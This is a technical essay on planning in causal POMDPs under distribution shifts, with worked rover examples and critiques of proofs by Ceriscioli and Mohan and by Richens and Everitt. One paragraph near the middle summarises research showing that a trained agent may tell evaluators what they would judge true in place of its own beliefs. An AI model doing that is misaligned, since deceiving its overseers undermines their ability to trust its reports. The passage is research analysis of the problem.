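Correa and Bareinboim (2020), in *A Calculus for Stochastic Interventions*, give the example of a school where motivated students seek tutoring. The school then makes tutoring compulsory for students with low grades and closes it to everyone else. Tutoring now depends on grades instead of motivation, so the change removes the arrow from motivation to tutoring and adds one from grades to tutoring.

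The other example is a policy that cuts smaking among people under 21 by 90%. In the model, age affects smoking only through risk factors such as peer pressure. Under the policy, someone under 21 is a tenth as likely to smoke as their risk factors would otherwise imply. Age becomes a direct cause of smoking, and the risk factors still affect it.

Local interventions cannot add an arrow in this way, but we can define them without knowing the graph. For example, "swap positive and negative" is a complete instruction for any variable with those two values, whatever its causes. We can also define mixtures of local interventions, and a stochastic shift intervention with one fixed matrix, without knowing the graph.

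A general soft intervention can make a variable depend on other variables, so whether it is allowed depends on the graph. For example, Richens and Everitt point out that if Y is a cause of X, a new mechanism P′(y | x) would add an arrow from X to Y and create a cycle. They limit their analysis to local interventions and mixtures of them because they want to show that a causal graph can be learned from an agent's behaviour, and defining the shifts in terms of that graph would assume part of the answer.

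This freedom applies only to defining a shift. To predict how swapped readings affect anything else, an agent still needs to know which variables depend on the reading.

### Can a stochastic shift reach every target?

Ceriscioli and Mohan claim in Proposition 1 that a stochastic shift intervention can produce any target distribution P′(X | pa). If so, matrices would be as expressive as general soft interventions that keep the same parents.

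The proof sets every row of the matrix equal to the target distribution. The intervention then draws a new value of X from the target, whatever the old value was. This works for a variable without parents, and a single matrix is enough to produce any given target.

If X has parents, however, the target distribution depends on their values, so the matrix does too. For the sensor shift, the proof uses one matrix if there is a slip, which makes every reading positive with probability 0.9, and another if there is none, which makes every reading positive with probability 0.6. But the definition gives each stochastic shift a single matrix, and the formula applies it regardless of the parents' values.

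The proposition is therefore true only if a shift may have a separate matrix for each combination of the parents' values, rather than one fixed matrix. In that case, a stochastic shift is just another way to write a new conditional table, and it is no longer independent of the graph, because choosing the matrix requires knowing which variables are the parents. This does not affect the main planning theorem in the same paper, whose proof uses only the transition probabilities under each shift.

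### What a fixed matrix cannot do

A fixed matrix can weaken a variable's response to its causes but never strengthen it. To measure the response, take two combinations of the parents' values and call the resulting distributions of X p and q. Their total variation distance is

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ_i |p_i − q_i|

The distance is 0 if the causes make no difference and 1 if p and q have no value in common. For a variable with two values, it is the difference between two probabilities. For the rover's reading, the distance between slip and no slip is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

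Applying the matrix A to both distributions gives p′ and q′, where p′_j = Σ_i p_i a_ij and likewise for q′. Then

TV(p′, q′) = ½ Σ_j |Σ_i (p_i − q_i) a_ij|
≤ ½ Σ_j Σ_i |p_i − q_i| a_ij
= ½ Σ_i |p_i − q_i| = TV(p, q)

The inequality holds because the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values. The next step holds because each row of A sums to one. Intuitively, the remapping depends only on the value of X, whatever caused it, so it cannot create a difference that was not already in X.

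This is a case of the data processing inequality, which *Doeblin Curves* (2026) states for a family of distance measures. *Strong Data Processing Inequalities and Φ-Sobolev Inequalities for Discrete Channels* (Raginsky, 2014) gives a sharper bound, in which the new distance is at most the old distance times the largest total variation distance between two rows of the matrix. In the matrix for the sensor shift, a positive reading stays positive with probability 0.9375 and a negative one becomes positive with probability 0.5625, so the rows are 0.375 apart. The old distance is 0.8, so the bound is 0.375 × 0.8 = 0.3, which is exactly the distance between the new rates of 0.9 and 0.6.

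The wheel shift instead increases the distance between driving and parking from 0.2 to 0.7, which no fixed matrix can do. We can also see this directly from the slip rates. A parked rover never slips, so to preserve that, the matrix must always turn "no slip" into "no slip". It can then only remove slips that would have happened, which leaves the driving rate at 0.2 or lower.

The range of mechanisms a fixed matrix can produce depends on how strongly the variable originally responded to its situation. If X has two values and we compare two situations, each possible mechanism is a point in a square whose axes give the probability of one value of X in each situation. The four deterministic maps give the corners of a parallelogram, and their mixtures fill it. Its area equals the distance between X's original distributions in the two situations. Fixed matrices can therefore produce 80% of all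 possible pairs of detection and false-alarm rates, but only 20% of the possible pairs of slip rates for driving and parking.

A smaller distance is necessary but not sufficient for a fixed matrix to produce the new sensor from the old one. Suppose the new sensor never misses a slip and has a false-alarm rate of 0.3. The distance falls from 0.8 to 0.7, but no fixed matrix works. The old sensor can give either reading when there is a slip, so the matrix would have to turn both readings into positives, which would make the false-alarm rate 1 instead of 0.3.

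A theorem by the statistician David Blackwell gives the exact condition. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) presents it as a choice between two sensors for the same hidden state. The old sensor is at least as useful as the new one for every decision if and only if some fixed matrix turns the old sensor's output into the new one's. The sensor with no missed slips fails this condition because its negative readings prove there was no slip, which no reading of the old sensor could do. *Transitional Conditional Independence* (2021) emphasizes that Blackwell's definition requires one matrix that works for every state at once. The proof of Proposition 1 drops that requirement.

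Fixed matrices thus suit damage that acts on a variable after its causes have set its value, such as noise, jamming or crossed wires. They can't describe a repair that makes a sensor more informative. The shift set therefore depends on which domain the designer modelled first. If the original model is of a rover with a loose sensor, no fixed matrix can describe tightening the mounting. The reverse is true of tyres, where a model built on worn tyres can describe new ones by removing 5/7 of the slips.

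### What the shift set has to contain

A planner compares actions, so it needs to predict what each action would do after the shift, including actions it has not tried since the shift. A description of the shift that matches the data so far may not provide these predictions. Suppose the rover used to drive in half of its steps and park in the other half, and technicians count the slips after a wheel shift. The table compares the true shift with two fixed matrices meant to reproduce it. Both matrices keep existing slips and turn some of the other steps into slips.

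| Description | Slip while driving | Slip while parked | Slip overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0.2 | 0 | 0.10 |
| True wheel shift | 0.7 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Matrix fitted to driving steps | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Matrix fitted to all steps | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The matrix fitted to all steps matches the overall slip rate as long as the rover parks as often as before. If the rover stops parking, the rate will be 0.7, not 0.42. The matrix fitted to driving steps is right about driving, but it implies that parking hardly helps, although parking prevents every slip. The driving version of the matrix from the proof of Proposition 1 would do even worse if the rover used it while parked, since it would predict a slip rate of 0.7 for both actions. In each case, the plan changes how often a cause takes each value, and an error that the old mix of values hid begins to matter.

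Each entry in the shift set should therefore give the new distribution of the changed variable for every combination of action and parent values that the agent's plans could bring about. The wheel shift can be written as one matrix per action. The matrix for driving forces a slip with probability 0.625 and otherwise changes nothing, which gives a slip probability of 0.625 + 0.375 × 0.2 = 0.7. The matrix for parking is the identity, which changes nothing. It is simpler to write the new table directly, with a slip probability of 0.7 for driving and 0 for parking.

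A separate matrix for each combination of the old parents is also not enough if a shift could make a variable depend on something new. Suppose that in freezing weather the sensor's accuracy begins to depend on the battery level. The designer can either use a general soft intervention that adds an arrow from the battery to the reading, or include that arrow in the original model with the same probabilities for every battery level, so that the shift changes only the numbers. The second option doubles the size of the reading's table if the battery level has two values.

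A fixed matrix is still a good choice when the designer has a physical reason to think that the fault doesn't depend on the variable's causes, because it has fewer free numbers than a full replacement table. For a reading with two values and three binary parents, the matrix has two free numbers and the table has eight. If the original mechanism is known, the designer can measure the new rate of positive readings in two situations where the old rates differed, work out the matrix, and predict the other six rates. If the fault does depend on the causes, some of those predictions will be wrong, and measurements in a third situation may reveal this.

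We can also change the variables. Correa and Bareinboim work with structural causal models, where each variable is a fixed function of its parents and of some outside random variables. The rover's slips fit this form if we add a variable for grip, which is poor with probability 0.2 at each step, and let the wheels slip exactly when the rover is driving and grip is poor. The model's predictions stay the same, but the wheel shift now raises the probability of poor grip to 0.7. Grip has no parents, so one fixed matrix can describe that change, and the parked rover still never slips. This approach requires an extra hidden variable, which can be large. To allow every possible change in a binary variable with three binary parents, the hidden variable may need 256 values, one for each way of assigning an outcome to the eight combinations of parents.

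## How does an agent plan for a known shift, and does it need a causal model?

If an agent knows which shift has occurred, it can replace the changed mechanism in its causal model, keep the others, and solve the resulting model as an ordinary POMDP. A causal model is therefore enough for planning under known shifts. Whether an agent needs one depends on how many shifts it has to handle and on how it learns about them.

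### Solving the shifted model

The value of a policy π at a belief b is the expected sum of discounted rewards from following π. For a known shift σ, Ceriscioli and Mohan write it as

V^π(b; σ) = Σ_s b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′,o′} O(s′, o′) Σ_s b(s) ∏ T_i(v′_i | a, pa(v′_i); σ) · V^π(b′; σ)

Here a is the action that π picks at b, and b′ is the belief after that action and the observation o′. The first term is the immediate reward. The second term sums the discounted value of continuing from each possible next state and observation, weighted by its probability.

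The shift enters through the factors T_i. The new belief b′ also depends on these factors, so the agent has to use the new mechanism both to predict what its actions will do and to interpret what it observes.

This equation evaluates a given policy. To find the best policy, the agent picks the action with the highest value at each belief, and any POMDP solver can do this for the shifted model. The agent usually must solve the whole problem again, because one changed mechanism can alter the best action at many beliefs. The causal factorisation saves work in building the new model, but not necessarily in solving it.

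### Choosing a route

Suppose the rover can reach an address by a steep route or a flat one. The steep route takes one step on the slope and gives a reward of 10, or 0 if the rover slips. The flat route always gives 6. If the rover slips with probability p, the steep route's average reward is 10 − 10p, so it is better when p is below 0.4.

| Domain | Positive readings on the slope | Steep route | Flat route | Better route |
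|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0.26 | 8 | 6 | Steep |
| Wheel shift | 0.66 | 3 | 6 | Flat |
| Sensor shift | 0.66 | 8 | 6 | Steep |

The wheel shift and the sensor shift cause alarms equally often, but the best route differs between them. If the rover responded to frequent alarms by always taking the flat route, it would lose 2 per trip under the sensor shift, while ignoring them would lose it 3 per trip under the wheel shift.

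The sensor shift does not affect the choice of route, but it can affect what the rover should do later. Suppose that after the steep route the rover can give up 2 for an inspection that recovers 5 of the 10 lost if there was a slip. The inspection is worthwhile if the probability of a slip is above 0.4. After a positive reading, that probability is 0.69 with no shift, 0.95 under the wheel shift and 0.27 under the sensor shift. After a negative reading, it is at most 0.21 in all three domains. The rover should therefore inspect only after a positive reading, and not at all if the sensor has shifted.

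Without discounting, the option to inspect raises the value of the steep route to 8 + 0.26 × (0.69 × 5 − 2) ≈ 8.38 when there is no shift. Under the wheel shift, the value rises to 4.83, still below that of the flat route. Under the sensor shift, the value stays at 8. If the rover kept using its old sensor model after a sensor shift, it would inspect on 66% of its trips, and the steep route would be worth only 7.58.

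### Errors in the model

An agent may know which mechanism has changed without knowing the new probabilities exactly. Suppose the rover's estimate of the slip probability is off by at most ε. Its estimate of the steep route's value is then off by at most 10ε, while its value for the flat route is exact. It chooses the wrong route only if the true probability and the estimate lie on opposite sides of 0.4. The true probability is then within ε of 0.4, so the rover loses at most 10ε on average. For example, if the true probability is 0.45 and the rover estimates 0.38, it takes the steep route and earns 5.5 on average instead of 6, a loss of 0.5, which is within the bound of 10 × 0.07 = 0.7.

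Theorem 3 of Richens and Everitt generalizes this for a single decision. If the causal model is exact and includes all common causes, an agent can use it to find an optimal policy for any soft intervention and any utility function over the model's variables. If each probability in the model is off by at most a small ε, the agent can still find policies whose regret grows linearly in ε.

The proof treats each mechanism as the true one plus an error of order ε. Multiplying the mechanisms gives a joint distribution with an error of order ε, so each decision's expected utility also has an error of order ε. The constant depends on the model. With ten binary variables, for example, the error in the probability of any event can be up to 10ε. A plan with many steps reuses the mechanisms at every step, so its errors can also add up.

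### Inferring a causal model from an agent's choices

Conversely, Richens and Everitt's main result is that if an agent does well under a large enough set of shifts, we can recover a causal model of the environment from its choices.

Three shifts are not enough for this, because the rover could always choose correctly by storing a list of one route per domain. An observer who knew the payoffs could infer from the list only that the slip probability is above 0.4 under the wheel shift and below 0.4 otherwise.

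An optimal agent's choices under more shifts reveal more about the causal model. Take the version of the rover's model with a grip variable, where grip is poor with probability 0.2 whatever the rover does, and driving on poor grip causes a slip. Suppose a shift leaves grip unchanged with probability q and forces it to be poor with probability 1 − q. The steep route is better by 2 when nothing changes (q = 1), and the flat route is better by 6 when grip is always poor (q = 0). The two routes are equally good when 2q = 6(1 − q), or q = 0.75. An optimal rover takes the flat route below that value and the steep route above it.

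An observer can infer the probability of poor grip from the point at which the rover switches routes, without seeing a slip or a sensor reading. The 6 follows from the payoffs alone, because the outcome under that shift is certain. If the rover switches at q = 0.75, the steep route must be better by 2 when nothing changes. It is therefore worth 8, so the probability of poor grip is 0.2.

Richens and Everitt describe the agent as a policy oracle, a function that takes a shift and returns a policy for the shifted environment. Their Theorem 1 assumes an oracle that returns an optimal policy for every mixture of local interventions on the environment's variables, including variables the agent can't observe. For almost all decision tasks that meet two assumptions, these policies determine the causal graph and every mechanism among the variables that influence the utility.

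The first assumption is that the decision does not affect the utility by changing the environment. Predicting tomorrow's weather meets this condition, but watering a lawn does not. The second, domain dependence, is that no single policy is optimal for every distribution of the environment. If the flat route had a utility of 11, for example, the rover would always take it, and the observer could learn nothing about grip from its choices. The observer also has to know the utility function and the list of variables.

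"Almost all" excludes finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes how much the payoff varies but never its average. Such cases would have probability zero if the environment's parameters were drawn from any smooth distribution.

The proof starts from the utility and recovers the mechanisms of the variables that affect it directly, then those of their causes, and so on. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition that an agent can control the utility under all these disturbances only if it accounts for all the utility's direct and indirect causes. To find the parents of a variable X, the observer considers interventions that fix all the other variables. If changing the fixed value of just one of them, Y, changes the distribution of X, then Y is a parent of X.

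The theorem does not cover variables that don't affect the utility. When the rover only chooses a route, the slip sensor affects neither the payoff nor the choice, so the rover's policies contain no information about the sensor. When the rover decides whether to inspect, the sensor's reading affects the choice, and the theorem covers the sensor's mechanism too.

Theorem 2 relaxes the assumption that the oracle is optimal. If the oracle's regret is at most δ under every shift, its policies determine an approximate causal model, and for small δ the errors in the model's probabilities grow linearly in δ. For example, if the rover's regret is at most 0.3, it may switch routes anywhere between q = 0.7125 and q = 0.7875, and the observer's estimate of the probability of poor grip will be between 0.16 and 0.24. The observer may miss arrows for weak effects, but the method never adds false ones.

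Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 random environments. Each had a decision with two options and two hidden binary variables, one of which caused the other. The simulated agent chose at random whenever both options met its regret limit. When this limit was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the options before the shift, the method still correctly identified which variable caused the other in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the researchers computed the agent's choices from the true model, the simulation tests how well the method extracts a model, not whether trained agents have one.

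### When actions change the environment

Richens and Everitt's first assumption excludes most planning problems, because a planner usually acts to change its environment. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a version of the theorem without this assumption. Mediation means that an action affects the utility through the environment, as when a robot in a factory moves and transforms products.

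The workshop version by Ceriscioli and Mohan gives an example with two binary variables, A and B, and a binary decision D. D influences B. The agent earns 1 if D equals A and 0 otherwise. The observer does not know whether B influences A. In fact, A is 0 with probability 0.7 if B is 0 and 0.1 if B is 1.

The observer starts with the shift that forces B to 0. The agent's best decision is D = 0, which is right with probability 0.7. If a shift instead forces A to 1, the best decision is D = 1. The observer then mixes the two, using the first shift with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. The expected payoffs are:

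- for D = 0: 0.7q
- for D = 1: 0.3q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.7q

They are equal at q = 1/1.4 = 5/7. The observer does not know the 0.7, but can call it x and do the same calculation, which puts the switch at q = 1/(2x). An observer who sees the agent switch at 5/7 can therefore infer that x = 0.7.

The observer then forces B to 1, which makes D = 1 the best decision, and mixes this shift with one that forces A to 0. The agent switches at q = 5/9, so A is 1 with probability 0.9 under the first shift. Because the distribution of A depends on the value forced on B, B must be a cause of A.

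To locate each switch, the algorithm draws values of q at random between 0 and 1 and counts how often the agent picks the decision that is best under the second shift. In the first mixture, the agent picks D = 1 in about 5/7 of the draws. For an optimal agent, halving the interval at each query would be faster and would locate the switch to within about 0.001 after ten queries.

Mediation is not a problem here because forcing B cuts the arrow from D to B, so the agent's action has no effect on the environment during these queries. The observer therefore cannot learn from them how D normally affects B. The algorithm needs that mechanism as an input, along with the mechanisms of any other variables that the decision affects directly, so the observer must know part of the causal model in advance.

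This requirement is weaker in a POMDP, where an action often affects only the next step. Ceriscioli and Mohan model two consecutive steps and treat the earlier action as one more variable of the environment. The observer can then set that action to different values and recover its effects on the next state. But the construction keeps only the reward from the second step, so the oracle has to be optimal for that reward alone. An agent that maximizes long-run reward may give up some of the second step's reward to gain more later, and then its policy is not the oracle the method needs.

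The workshop version assumes an optimal oracle and leaves the case of agents with some regret to future work. The work required also grows exponentially with the number of variables. For ten binary variables with no known arrows, the bound on the number of switches to locate is on the order of 100,000.

### Varying the goals instead of the shifts

A related result keeps the environment fixed and varies what the agent has to achieve. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that pursue sequences of up to n subgoals in a fully observed environment. For each goal, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The agent's policy then determines every transition probability P with an error of at most

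√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.2, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.06. The bound shrinks as the agent can handle longer sequences.

The proof uses goals that the agent can reach in either of two ways. Suppose the rover can see its slips and has to bet on how many it will have in its next 100 drives. Its first action decides whether it bets on at most k slips or on more than k. With a slip probability of 0.2, an optimal rover bets on more than k slips if k is 19 or lower and on at most k if k is 20 or higher. An observer who sees where the rover switches bets can infer that the slip probability is about 0.2.

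However, Richens and colleagues prove that when an agent pursues only immediate goals, even an optimal policy puts no useful bound on the transition probabilities.

The term "world model" has several meanings, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that even a policy can count as containing one implicitly. In the 2025 theorem, a world model is an approximate transition function, which contains less information than a causal model. For example, the rover's causal graph and the reversed graph give the same transition function but different predictions about a jammed sensor. An agent could therefore achieve every goal in an unchanged environment and still lack the information it needs to plan after a shift.

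*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomize and to partially observed environments. The extension requires δ < 1/2, because an agent with δ = 1/2 could choose between the two opening actions by tossing a coin. For deterministic agents in fully observed environments, Cifuentes also shows that far fewer goals are enough and that the error can shrink in proportion to log n / n.

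The extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. In the proof, an optimal agent makes one informed choice at the start and then moves at random, which works because the goals have no deadline. Cifuentes points out that the goals refer to hidden states, so the agent can achieve one without knowing it. If the goals referred only to observations, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world. The rover's payoffs do depend on something hidden, because a slip subtracts 10 whether or not the sensor detects it.

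### How much an agent has to know

The theorems about shifts apply to agents that have good policies for every mixture of local interventions, including those that change many variables at once. An agent built for sparse shifts doesn't have to meet that standard, so the theorems don't prove that it needs a complete causal model. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer shifts to still have some causal knowledge, but less of it.

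What an agent must know also depends on how it is told about the shift. An instruction such as "grip is as before with probability 0.75 and poor otherwise" is useful only if the rover knows how often grip was poor before. If a technician instead tells the rover that the slip probability is now 0.7, the rover can choose a route by comparing 0.7 with 0.4, without knowing the old slip rate. To decide about an inspection, it would still need to know the sensor's mechanism, which the technician's message does not include. A description of one new mechanism can therefore replace the agent's knowledge of that mechanism, but not its knowledge of the others.

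Richens and Everitt argue that their result also applies to agents that don't know the shift, since an agent that does well without this information could do equally well when given it, by ignoring it. The argument is valid, but few agents may satisfy its premise, because the theorem measures regret against a policy that is optimal for the actual shift. Suppose either the wheel shift or the sensor shift has occurred, and the rover has to choose a route before seeing any readings. Its regret could be 3 if it takes the steep route and 2 if it takes the flat one. Causal knowledge would not let it avoid both risks, so the theorem, which is about agents with small regret under every shift, does not apply to it.

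The theorems concern the information in a policy, not how the agent computes the policy. Richens and Everitt call the policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. A rover that followed the rule "take the steep route if q is above 0.75" would fit this description for the grip variable, although it stores no slip probability and does no causal reasoning. If the flat route's reward changed to 7, a rover with an explicit model could work out a new rule at once. A rover with only the old rule would first have to recover the slip probability from it, as the observer does.

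The theorems also do not imply that training will produce a robust agent. Richens and Everitt say that training across many environments creates an incentive to learn a causal model, but that an agent can't learn one if its training data do not determine it. The rover's ordinary driving data also fit the reversed graph, so without further assumptions they are not enough to guarantee good plans after every shift.

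Even if a trained agent's policy contains a causal model, asking the agent may not be a reliable way to obtain it. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, also define an agent as a policy oracle, and call it robustly capable if its policy is optimal under every shift. In their example, an AI system answers questions about the weather from a station's reports. When the station's wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind", a robustly capable system that knows about the fault relies on the station's other measurements. But Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. Training may instead produce an agent that gives the answers its evaluators would judge true, which can differ from its own beliefs when the evaluators can't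 observe what the question is about.

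## How does an agent plan when it does not know what has changed?

An agent that does not know which shift has occurred can treat the shift as another hidden variable. It gives each shift in its shift set a starting probability, updates these probabilities after every observation, and picks the actions that do best on average across the shifts. Some actions are then worth taking only because they help tell the shifts apart.

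### A joint belief over state and shift

The agent keeps a joint belief b(s, σ), the probability that the current state is s and the shift is σ. Ceriscioli and Mohan let this belief start as the product of two separate beliefs, b(s, σ) = b(s) · b(σ). They point out that the two become coupled because each observation depends on both the state and the shift, so the agent has to track them together.

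Suppose the rover starts with a probability of 0.8 for no shift, 0.1 for the wheel shift and 0.1 for the sensor shift. It drives for one step and gets a positive reading. The joint probability of a wheel shift, a slip and a positive reading is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.063. There are six such products, one for each combination of domain and slip or no slip. They add up to 0.34, the overall probability of a positive reading, and dividing each by 0.34 gives the new joint belief:

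| Domain | Slip | No slip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0.424 | 0.188 | 0.612 |
| Wheel shift | 0.185 | 0.009 | 0.194 |
| Sensor shift | 0.053 | 0.141 | 0.194 |
| Total | 0.662 | 0.338 | 1 |

The two shifts are still equally probable, but a slip has probability 0.95 under the wheel shift and only 0.27 under the sensor shift. If the agent kept separate beliefs about the shift and the slip, it would have only the total probability of each. Multiplying these totals would give a wheel shift with a slip a probability of 0.662 × 0.194, or about 0.13, when the correct value is 0.185.

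The difference matters if the rover later learns more about the state. Suppose it inspects its parcel and finds that the wheels did not slip. Only the "no slip" column remains, so the probability of a sensor shift rises to 0.141 / 0.338, or about 0.42, and that of a wheel shift falls to 0.03. If the rover kept separate beliefs about the state and the shift, the inspection would not change its belief about the shift.

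Without an inspection, this rover could plan using only the totals, because a slip at one step does not affect the next. In most planning problems, part of the state carries over between steps, as a robot's position does, so the agent needs the joint belief even to predict its next observation.

### The update rule

Proposition 2 of Ceriscioli and Mohan gives the general update. After action a and observation o′, Bayes' rule says that

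b′(s′, σ) = P(o′ | s′, σ, a, b) · P(s′, σ | a, b) / P(o′ | a, b)

The first factor is O(s′, o′), which is 1 or 0 because the new state includes the observation. The second factor adds up the ways of reaching s′. Since the shift stays the same during the step, only old states paired with the same σ contribute:

P(s′, σ | a, b) = Σ_s P(s′ | s, a, σ) b(s, σ)

The transition probability is a product of mechanisms, in which σ replaces the ones it changes. The result is

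b′(s′, σ) = O(s′, o′) / P(o′ | a, b) · Σ_s b(s, σ) ∏ T_i(v′_i | a, pa(v′_i); σ)

This is the ordinary belief update, done once for each shift. The shifts affect one another only through the denominator, which is the same for all of them. Adding up over the new states gives the rule for the shift alone:

b′(σ) = b(σ) · P(o′ | a, b, σ) / P(o′ | a, b)

An observation makes a shift more probable if the observation was more likely under that shift than on average across the possible shifts, weighted by the agent's prior probabilities. A shift with zero probability stays at zero whatever the agent observes.

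Now the rover parks and gets another positive reading. A parked rover never slips, so this must be a false alarm, which has probability 0.1 with no shift or a wheel shift and 0.6 with a sensor shift. The average probability of a false alarm, weighted by the current belief, is about 0.197. The probability of a sensor shift is therefore now 0.194 × 0.6 / 0.197, or about 0.59.

| Domain | At the start | After a positive reading while driving | After a second one while parked |
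|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| Wheel shift | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Sensor shift | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.59 |

Collecting more readings while driving would not have shown the rover which of the two shifts had occurred, because a positive reading has probability 0.66 under both. To find out, the rover has to choose an action whose outcome probabilities differ between the two shifts.

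### When is a test worth its cost?

Suppose the rover is certain that either the wheel shift or the sensor shift has occurred, but not both. It can fit chains to its wheels or recalibrate its sensor, and either choice ends the task. The right repair earns a reward of 10, which stands for the deliveries it makes possible, and the wrong one earns 0. Before choosing, the rover can take one parked reading, which reduces its total reward by 1. Rewards are not discounted.

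If the rover tests first, it should recalibrate after a positive reading and fit chains after a negative one. Under the wheel shift, the parked reading is negative with probability 0.9, so this plan is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8. Under the sensor shift, the reading is positive with probability 0.6, so the plan is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5.

An α-vector lists the value of one plan in each case the agent considers possible. If p is the probability of a wheel shift, the three plans have these α-vectors and average values:

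| Plan | Wheel shift | Sensor shift | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit chains | 10 | 0 | 10p |
| Recalibrate | 0 | 10 | 10 − 10p |
| Test first | 8 | 5 | 5 + 3p |

The rover should test first if p is between 5/13 (about 0.38) and 5/7 (about 0.71). Testing beats recalibrating above the lower limit, where 5 + 3p > 10 − 10p, and beats fitting chains below the upper limit, where 5 + 3p > 10p. After the two positive readings in the earlier example, p would be 1/7 if the rover could rule out "no shift", so it should recalibrate without another test.

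At p = 0.5, testing first is worth 6.5 and an immediate repair is worth 5. A rover that knew the shift would get 10. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012) point out more generally, in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, that an agent with uncertain dynamics cannot expect to do better than one that knows them. They do equally well if, for example, the uncertain agent's prior contains only the true model.

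### Why the value function is piecewise linear and convex

Each plan's average value is a straight line when plotted against p. The rover picks the plan whose line is highest at its current p, so the optimal value is a chain of straight segments that bends upwards. This shape is called piecewise linear and convex (PWLC). The optimal value also has this shape for a causal POMDP with an unknown shift and any finite number of steps (Ceriscioli and Mohan, Theorem 1). With more states or shifts, flat surfaces replace the lines.

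The proof is by induction on the number of actions left. With one action left, the best value is

V_0(b) = max_a Σ_{s,σ} R(s, a) b(s, σ)

This is the highest of finitely many linear functions of b, one for each action. Now suppose the claim holds for V_{n−1}, so that V_{n−1}(b) is the highest value of Σ_{s,σ} α_j(s, σ) b(s, σ) over a finite list of α-functions. Each α_j gives the value of one later plan for each pair of state and shift. With one more action,

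V_n(b) = max_a [ Σ_{s,σ} R(s, a) b(s, σ) + γ Σ_{o′} P(o′ | a, b) V_{n−1}(b′) ]

The updated belief b′ is not linear in b, because the update divides by P(o′ | a, b). But the formula multiplies V_{n−1}(b′) by that same probability, so the two cancel. For each observation o′ and later plan j, what remains is linear in b, with coefficients

g_{a,o′,j}(s, σ) = Σ_{s′} O(s′, o′) P(s′ | s, a, σ) α_j(s′, σ)

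For the parked test, recalibrating after a positive reading contributes 0.1 × 0 = 0 under the wheel shift and 0.6 × 10 = 6 under the sensor shift. Fitting chains after a negative reading contributes 9 and 0, respectively. The totals are 9 and 6, and subtracting 1 from each for running the test gives (8, 5).

The agent can pick a different later plan for each observation. Let κ be a rule that assigns a later plan κ(o′) to every possible observation. Picking the best plan separately for each observation is the same as picking the best rule, so V_n is the highest linear function given by any of these α-functions:

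α_{a,κ}(s, σ) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_{o′} g_{a,o′,κ(o′)}(s, σ)

There are finitely many actions, observations and later plans, so there are finitely many rules. V_n is therefore the maximum of finitely many linear functions, which makes it piecewise linear and convex.

The set of α-functions has to include one for every combination of an action and an assignment of later plans to observations. The notation in Ceriscioli and Mohan's proof leaves this unclear. Its last step lists one function per action, but each function depends on the later plans that are best at the current belief b. Read literally, this step gives either one function per action, which is too few, or a different set for each belief, in which case the proof does not show that the whole collection is finite.

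The rover shows why one function per action is too few. Suppose it may test up to twice before a repair. After the first test, it can fit chains, recalibrate, or test again and then repair. There are two possible readings and three later plans for each, so there are nine plans that begin with a test. Two of these are the best choice for some values of p:

- Recalibrate after a positive reading and fit chains after a negative one. The α-vector is (8, 5), as before.
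- Recalibrate after a positive reading and test again after a negative one. Under the wheel shift, this is worth 0.9 × 8 − 1 = 6.2, and under the sensor shift, it is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 − 1 = 7.

Both plans start with the same action, but the second is better when p is below about 0.53 and the first is better above that. The full solution has four segments:

| Probability of a wheel shift | Best plan |
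|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Recalibrate |
| 0.33 to 0.53 | Test, and test again after a negative reading |
| 0.53 to 0.71 | Test once, then repair |
| Above 0.71 | Fit chains |

The gap is in the notation and does not affect the theorem. Kaelbling and colleagues count the plans for ordinary POMDPs correctly, including every way of assigning a later plan to each observation. The number of plans can grow very quickly, which affects how much computation planning takes but not the shape of the value function.

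Convexity reflects the value of information. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that an agent in the middle of the belief space, where it is most uncertain, cannot choose its actions very well and tends to get less reward. In the version with one test, a rover at p = 0.5 moves to p = 1/7 after a positive reading, which has probability 0.35, and to p = 9/13 after a negative one. Its best immediate repair is then worth 8.57 or 6.92, for a probability-weighted average of 7.5. Without the reading it could get only 5, so the information is worth 2.5, more than the 1 deducted for the test. At p = 0.9, the rover would fit chains whatever the reading, so the test would be worth nothing.

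### A classical result on a larger state space

The induction does not use the causal graph or the matrices of stochastic shift interventions. It needs only a hidden label σ that selects the transition function and never changes. If there are finitely many shifts, we can make the label part of the state and define

T̄((s, σ), a, (s′, σ′)) = T(s, a, s′; σ) if σ′ = σ, and 0 otherwise

The rewards and observations do not change. The enlarged model is an ordinary POMDP with one state for each pair (s, σ). The rover's model has four combinations of slip and reading and three domains, so its enlarged model has 12 states. Proposition 2 is the standard belief update for this POMDP, and Theorem 1 is the classical PWLC result, which Smallwood and Sondik published in 1973.

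The theorem would therefore also hold for shifts that change every mechanism at once, or for a list of unrelated POMDPs with the same states, actions and observations. It would hold even if the rewards depended on the shift, since the same proof works with R(s, a, σ) in place of R(s, a).

Ceriscioli and Mohan contrast their theorem with work by Soroush Saghafian, in which ambiguity about the model can destroy the PWLC property. They credit their causal formulation with preserving it, but a causal model would not be enough without a single prior over the shifts. The proof depends on the agent having that prior, which turns ambiguity about the model into ordinary uncertainty about a hidden variable.

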